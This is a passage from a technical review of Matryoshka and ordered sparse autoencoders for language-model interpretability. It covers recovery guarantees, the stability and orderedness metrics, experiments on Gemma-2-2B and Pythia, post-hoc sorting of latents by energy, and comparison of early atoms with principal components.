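The floor argument still works if the atoms are perpendicular, at most one is active for any input, and their energies differ. The atoms are then the principal components of the data, measured from zero, and their energies are the eigenvalues. Ordering them by decreasing energy minimises every prefix loss, so the nested optimum recovers the atoms in that order. This case also fits the joint-nesting theorem of Varıcı and colleagues.

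The guarantee requires perpendicular atoms, which rule out superposition. It covers only dictionaries that principal component analysis could have found without nested training, so it is of little use for interpreting a language model.

For overlapping atoms, an approximate guarantee is possible if the full code gets nearly all the weight. Suppose that one latent is active for each input. The nested loss of the true dictionary is then at most 1 − p(K) times the total energy of the data, because its full loss is zero. The minimiser can't have a higher nested loss than this, so its full loss is at most

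(1 − p(K)) / p(K) · (total energy)

With 99% of the weight on the full code, the minimiser leaves at most about 1% of the energy unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar's uniqueness result allows for small errors, so if the data are varied enough and the error is small enough, the learned atoms must be close to the true ones. But only 1% of the weight remains to put the latents in order, so we should expect training to find the order slowly.

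Chanin and colleagues reached a similar compromise by experiment. Their balance Matryoshka SAE gives shorter prefixes less weight, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the parent's prefix and 1 on the full dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. The parent latent showed absorption without that prefix and hedging when the prefix had too much weight.

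Chanin and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B with five prefixes, using ten random seeds for each setting. Weighting each prefix about 0.75 times as heavily as the next longer one improved several measures of how well latents capture single concepts. This reduces the shortest prefix's share of the total weight from 20% to about 10%. One measure, the removal of spurious concepts, improved with heavier weights on short prefixes, and they could not explain why. They also show that a single set of weights can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

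A third option is to require perfect reconstruction before considering the nested loss. If the true dictionary is unique up to order, only its reorderings remain, and minimizing the nested loss selects among them. With one active latent per input, the selected order is by decreasing energy. The theorem of Wang and colleagues holds in this restricted form if energy replaces frequency and no two energies are equal. But an analyst could get the same result by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder and sorting its atoms afterwards.

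This version also depends on an ordinary sparse autoencoder learning the true atoms, which has demanding conditions of its own. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose necessary and sufficient conditions in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*. In Dorrell's summary of their result, the atoms are recovered when features are extremely sparse and no two atoms have a positive dot product. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can meet the second requirement. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, that allows at most 4,608 atoms, compared with 65,536 in the largest dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues trained on it.

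## Measuring whether a trained dictionary is ordered and reproducible

Researchers have no general guarantee that nested training recovers a sparse dictionary in order, and no list of true features to check against, so they train the same autoencoder several times from different random seeds and compare the results. If two runs find different atoms, or the same atoms in different positions, then the atoms or their order depend on the seed.

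### Matching atoms between runs

The first step is to pair up the atoms. We compute the cosine similarity of every atom in one dictionary with every atom in the other, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Write μ(j) for the position of atom j's partner in the second dictionary. Wang and colleagues then compute two scores:

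stability = (1/K) · Σⱼ (cosine similarity of atom j and its partner)

orderedness = 1 − 6 · Σⱼ (j − μ(j))² / (K(K² − 1))

Orderedness is Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of positions. It is 1 if the orders agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose runs A and B each produce four atoms, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
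|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The best matching assigns A2 to B4 and A3 to B3. A2 is most similar to B3, but pairing them would leave A3 with B4, at a similarity of only 0.10. The stability is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60)/4 = 0.80. The partners of A1 to A4 are at positions 1, 4, 3 and 2, so the squared differences in position add up to 8 and the orderedness is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The two runs found similar atoms but put them in quite different orders.

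Repeating the calculation for only the first p atoms shows where in the dictionary the agreement lies. If we cut both dictionaries to two atoms before matching, A1 matches B1 and A2 matches B2. Stability is then 0.475, and orderedness is a perfect 1, although A2 and B2 have nothing in common. Orderedness gives bad matches as much weight as good ones, so it means little without the stability score. Matching the full dictionaries first and then averaging over A1 and A2 would instead give a stability of 0.875, so a report of prefix scores should state whether the dictionaries were cut before or after matching.

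Stability is above zero even by chance, because the algorithm picks the best pairs available. For two unrelated sets of 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, it is about 0.25.

Orderedness mostly measures coarse order. If 100 latents fall into five blocks of 20, with the blocks in the right order but the latents shuffled at random within each block, the average orderedness is still 0.96. The score therefore barely reflects the finer order that full-prefix training is meant to add.

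### Ordered autoencoders on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues first used synthetic data, where they could also compare each dictionary with the true one. Each input combined 5 of 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, and some atoms occurred much more often than others. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Autoencoder | Stability between seeds | Stability against the truth | Orderedness against the truth | Reconstruction error |
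|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.0073 |

The ordered autoencoder did better on every measure, including full reconstruction error, where there was no reason to expect an advantage. An ordinary autoencoder minimises only that error and could learn any dictionary that ordered training can reach. Its error was 3.5 times as large, so its training must have stopped at a poor solution. This also surprised Wang and colleagues. They trained with unit sweeping, which freezes latents one by one from the front, and with a schedule that gradually reduces the number of active latents to five from a much larger number. Some of the advantage may come from easier optimisation rather than a better optimum.

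The fixed Matryoshka result has a similar problem. Five equal blocks in the right order would give an orderedness of about 0.96, so a score of 0.119 means training did not even sort the blocks. The reported standard deviation for this score is 0.673, compared with 0.13 or less for the other designs. If 0.673 is correct, the average can't be distinguished from zero. The figure may be a misprint for 0.0673, but the score would still be very low.

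The first two columns also show that runs can agree with each other without being correct. If each run's errors point in unrelated directions, the similarity between two runs should be roughly the square of their similarity to the truth. For the ordered autoencoder, 0.814² is 0.66, almost exactly the measured value. By the same rule, the ordinary runs should have a similarity of about 0.23. Their measured similarity is 0.572, which is higher than their similarity to the truth, so they apparently make some of the same errors.

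Because of the surprising reconstruction result, Wang and colleagues ran a second test with less room for tuning. It used 32 atoms in 16 dimensions, with 3 active atoms, and five seeds. When the atoms were about equally common, the ordered, ordinary TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders all reached a stability of about 0.9 against the true atoms. The ordered one had an orderedness of about 0.5 and a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary ones. The large gain in stability therefore disappeared once the baselines trained well, while a moderate gain in order remained. The choice of prefix weights contributed to that remaining gain, because Wang and colleagues set them using the exponent that governed the atoms' frequencies, which nobody knows for a language model.

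They also noticed that the usual reconstruction error predicts stability poorly when some atoms are rare. Missing a feature that occurs in one input in a thousand hardly changes the average error. They proposed measuring the relative error of each feature's contribution on the inputs where it occurs, then averaging over features so that rare ones count equally. This tracked stability much better, but it requires knowing the true features.

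### Ordered autoencoders on language models

Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents with 80 active for Gemma-2-2B, using nine seeds per method. Ordered autoencoders had an orderedness close to 0.8. With fixed prefixes, orderedness was near zero over the first 128 latents, which formed a single block, and then rose to around 0.5. This is good evidence that block training leaves the order within a block arbitrary, as the theory predicts.

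The stability results were less favourable to the ordered autoencoders. They were more stable than random-prefix Matryoshka in the early part of the dictionary but less stable over the full dictionary, with the crossover between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the crossover came at about 128 latents, and fixed-prefix Matryoshka was more stable than the ordered design. When the two runs used different text collections, the Pile and Dolma, both scores dropped by 0.1 to 0.2.

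The ordered autoencoders reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. If the ordered models needed more training to reach the same loss, the extra training could itself have made them more consistent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that separate runs on Pythia-160M learn more similar features the longer they train.

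Frequent activity also gives early latents an advantage that doesn't depend on their position. In the Matryoshka dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues, the first sixteenth of the latents accounted for most of the activity, and frequently active latents tend to be more reproducible in ordinary dictionaries too. To isolate the effect of ordered training, we would need to compare early latents with equally active latents from an ordinary dictionary.

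### Agreement inherited from the starting point

Wang and colleagues also compared runs that used the same seed but different text. For the ordered autoencoders on Pythia-70M, orderedness over the full dictionary was nearly 1 and stability was 0.8. These scores don't by themselves show that training is reproducible, because two such runs start from identical dictionaries. Both scores therefore equal 1 before training begins, and any latent that doesn't change in either run still matches perfectly.

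This seems to be what happened to many late latents. When Wang and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with their starting points, full-length orderedness had hardly changed for the ordered autoencoders but had dropped considerably for the random-prefix ones. This experiment did not use unit sweeping, so the late latents probably received very little training signal.

Latents that barely move from their starting directions would also explain part of the low stability between seeds. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two sets of random directions match with a similarity below 0.1. The late part of an ordered dictionary may therefore be unstable because it is undertrained, independently of any merging of similar features. Reporting how far each latent has moved would distinguish the two explanations.

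The same doubt applies to another result that Wang and colleagues cite in favour of their method. They inserted single latents from a 65,536-latent dictionary into a 4,096-latent one and checked whether reconstruction improved, which would mean the small dictionary had missed something. Reconstruction improved for 73.8% of latents with BatchTopK and 33.8% with ordered training, so they conclude that the small ordered dictionary is more complete. But with ordered training, 64.8% of insertions made reconstruction worse, compared with 21.2% with BatchTopK. Undertrained latents from the large dictionary would produce this pattern even if the small one had missed a lot.

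Copying directions between runs creates a similar difficulty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains a Matryoshka SAE in repeated cycles, each time keeping the latents that matter most to the language model's predictions. After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. But each cycle copies the chosen latents' encoder directions into the next run and freezes them. Their survival shows that they remain useful, but independent runs might not have found them.

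### Consistency across sparse autoencoder designs

Song and colleagues measured reproducibility for a wider range of designs. Their score, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient, also uses Hungarian matching, but it takes the absolute value of each cosine similarity. An atom and its exact opposite therefore count as a perfect match, which is too lenient when latents can't be negative.

They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M with three seeds and dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B with two seeds. Each run used 500 million tokens. For each design, they report the setting with the highest consistency.

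| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Matryoshka training lowered consistency by 0.14 to 0.16 compared with BatchTopK, which selects active latents in the same way. Full-prefix training reduced average stability further in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the reduction seems to grow with the number of prefixes. This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and settings.

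For the TopK dictionary on Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched atoms rose with latent frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. This similarity also partly reflects meaning. Song and colleagues had one language model explain each latent and another rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 received an average rating of 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

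Atoms can be correct even when consistency between runs is low. In a synthetic test with 160 latents and only 80 true features, each run matched the truth at 0.95, but the runs matched one another at only 0.77. The spare latents had learned near-duplicates, and different runs matched up different copies. Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. The bound held in their tests, but it fails for the ordinary autoencoders of Wang and colleagues.

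Comparisons also need to hold the number of active latents fixed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features are stable with 64 active latents and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. It also predicts which features will be stable from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this method ranks them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone. Frequency therefore only partly explains stability, even though average stability follows it closely.

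*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test that matches encoder directions as well as atoms. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. This guards against the case that Nelson and colleagues identified, where two autoencoders have the same atoms but activate them on different inputs.

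Any such score should also be low when the model has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found a much smaller share of stable latents than in the trained GPT-2. Automatic explanations are a weaker check, because latents can receive plausible explanations even when they don't recur in other runs.

### Sorting a finished dictionary

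An analyst can sort the latents of an ordinary autoencoder after training instead of imposing an order during training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared sorting afterwards with Matryoshka training on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents.

They sorted the latents by either how often they were active or their energy (mean squared activation), then kept the first part of the dictionary and reduced the number of active latents in proportion. Sorting by energy gave better reconstruction at every length. This fits the earlier calculation, in which nested training puts high-energy atoms first, whatever their frequency.

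Sorting works because energy is very unevenly distributed across latents. In the middle of the range, a latent's energy falls roughly as a power of its rank, with an exponent between 1.03 and 1.27. If an exponent of 1.1 held throughout, the first quarter of a 65,536-latent dictionary would have about 93% of the total energy.

Matryoshka training still reconstructed better at every length. Sorting the Matryoshka dictionary afterwards improved reconstruction further, as we would expect if training with three fixed prefixes had not set the order within each block. The mean squared activations were also roughly level within each block and dropped at the boundaries. When Peter and Søgaard drew a random prefix length at every training step, these drops disappeared and the activity was concentrated at the front of the dictionary.

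As with the 2014 compression codes, sorting can't change what the latents represent. The first 16,000 latents of the sorted 66,000-latent dictionary did worse than those of the sorted 33,000-latent one. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, because keeping only some of the narrow latents that a broad feature splits into loses part of that feature. Sorting therefore can't give sparse dictionaries the nested minimisers they lack.

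It does leave the latents as interpretable as they were, whereas Matryoshka training produced less interpretable latents in this experiment. Peter and Søgaard asked Llama 3.1 to predict each latent's activations from a written explanation, and its predictions were less accurate for Matryoshka latents than for ordinary TopK ones. Within the Matryoshka dictionary, the correlation with the true activations was 0.74 for the shortest prefix and 0.57 for the longest, so the later latents again seem to be the less interpretable ones. Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used for their main test, and longer training might reduce the difference.

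Gao and colleagues studied a different kind of sorting, in which the strongest latents for each input come first. When a TopK autoencoder was trained with k active latents, its reconstructions improved as more latents were used, up to slightly more than k, and then got substantially worse. Adding a second loss with 4k active latents, at one eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly increased the error at k. Like rank nesting, this sorting gives the dictionary no fixed order to compare between runs.

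The natural baseline for reproducibility is a dictionary sorted by energy. Wang and colleagues did not sort their ordinary autoencoders, so an orderedness near zero was inevitable. If two runs find the same atoms and sorting places each within 5% of its rank in the other run, the orderedness is about 0.995. Real runs match less well, but a sorted TopK dictionary could plausibly rival the 0.8 that ordered training reached on Gemma, without losing stability.

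### Comparing early atoms with principal components

High stability and orderedness would still not show that nested training behaves like principal component analysis, since two runs could agree on some other order. A direct test compares the early atoms with the principal components of the same activations. Take the top m components v₁, …, vₘ, measured after subtracting the autoencoder's offset, and perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, qᵣ that span the first n atoms. Then

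overlap = (1/m) · Σᵢⱼ (vᵢ · qⱼ)²

This score is the average share of each component that lies within the span of the early atoms. In a d-dimensional space, a random span of r dimensions scores r/d on average, so 128 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score under 6% by chance. Only short prefixes are informative, because any dictionary whose first n atoms span the whole space scores 100%.

Non-negative latents require two opposite atoms to cover one component, so the number of atoms should sometimes exceed the number of components. Comparing m components with the first 2m atoms allows for this.

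The overlap counts every component equally, so the share of variance captured is a useful second measure. In the three-coordinate example with variances 9, 4 and 1, suppose two atoms span the first and third axes. Their overlap with the top two components is ½, but they capture 10 units of variance, or 77% of the 13 units that the top two components capture.

The most important control is an ordinary dictionary sorted by energy. Frequent, strong atoms will tend to lie where activations vary most, whether or not training was nested. Only an overlap with the principal components above this baseline would be evidence that nesting pushes the dictionary towards them. Running the test on the untrained dictionary would give the overlap before training.

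*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) compared latents that are active on a large share of inputs with principal components. Two latents with opposite atoms consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The other latents were not concentrated in the top five components. The pair was not easy to interpret, so closeness to a principal component did not make a latent more meaningful.

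The measurement did not compare atoms by their position in a nested dictionary, so it does not show whether nested training increases the overlap. We would expect the opposite pair because the latents are non-negative. The next few components had no similar pairs, which suggests that a sparse dictionary can resemble principal component analysis in its first direction and differ from it immediately afterwards, as the two-atom counterexample did.
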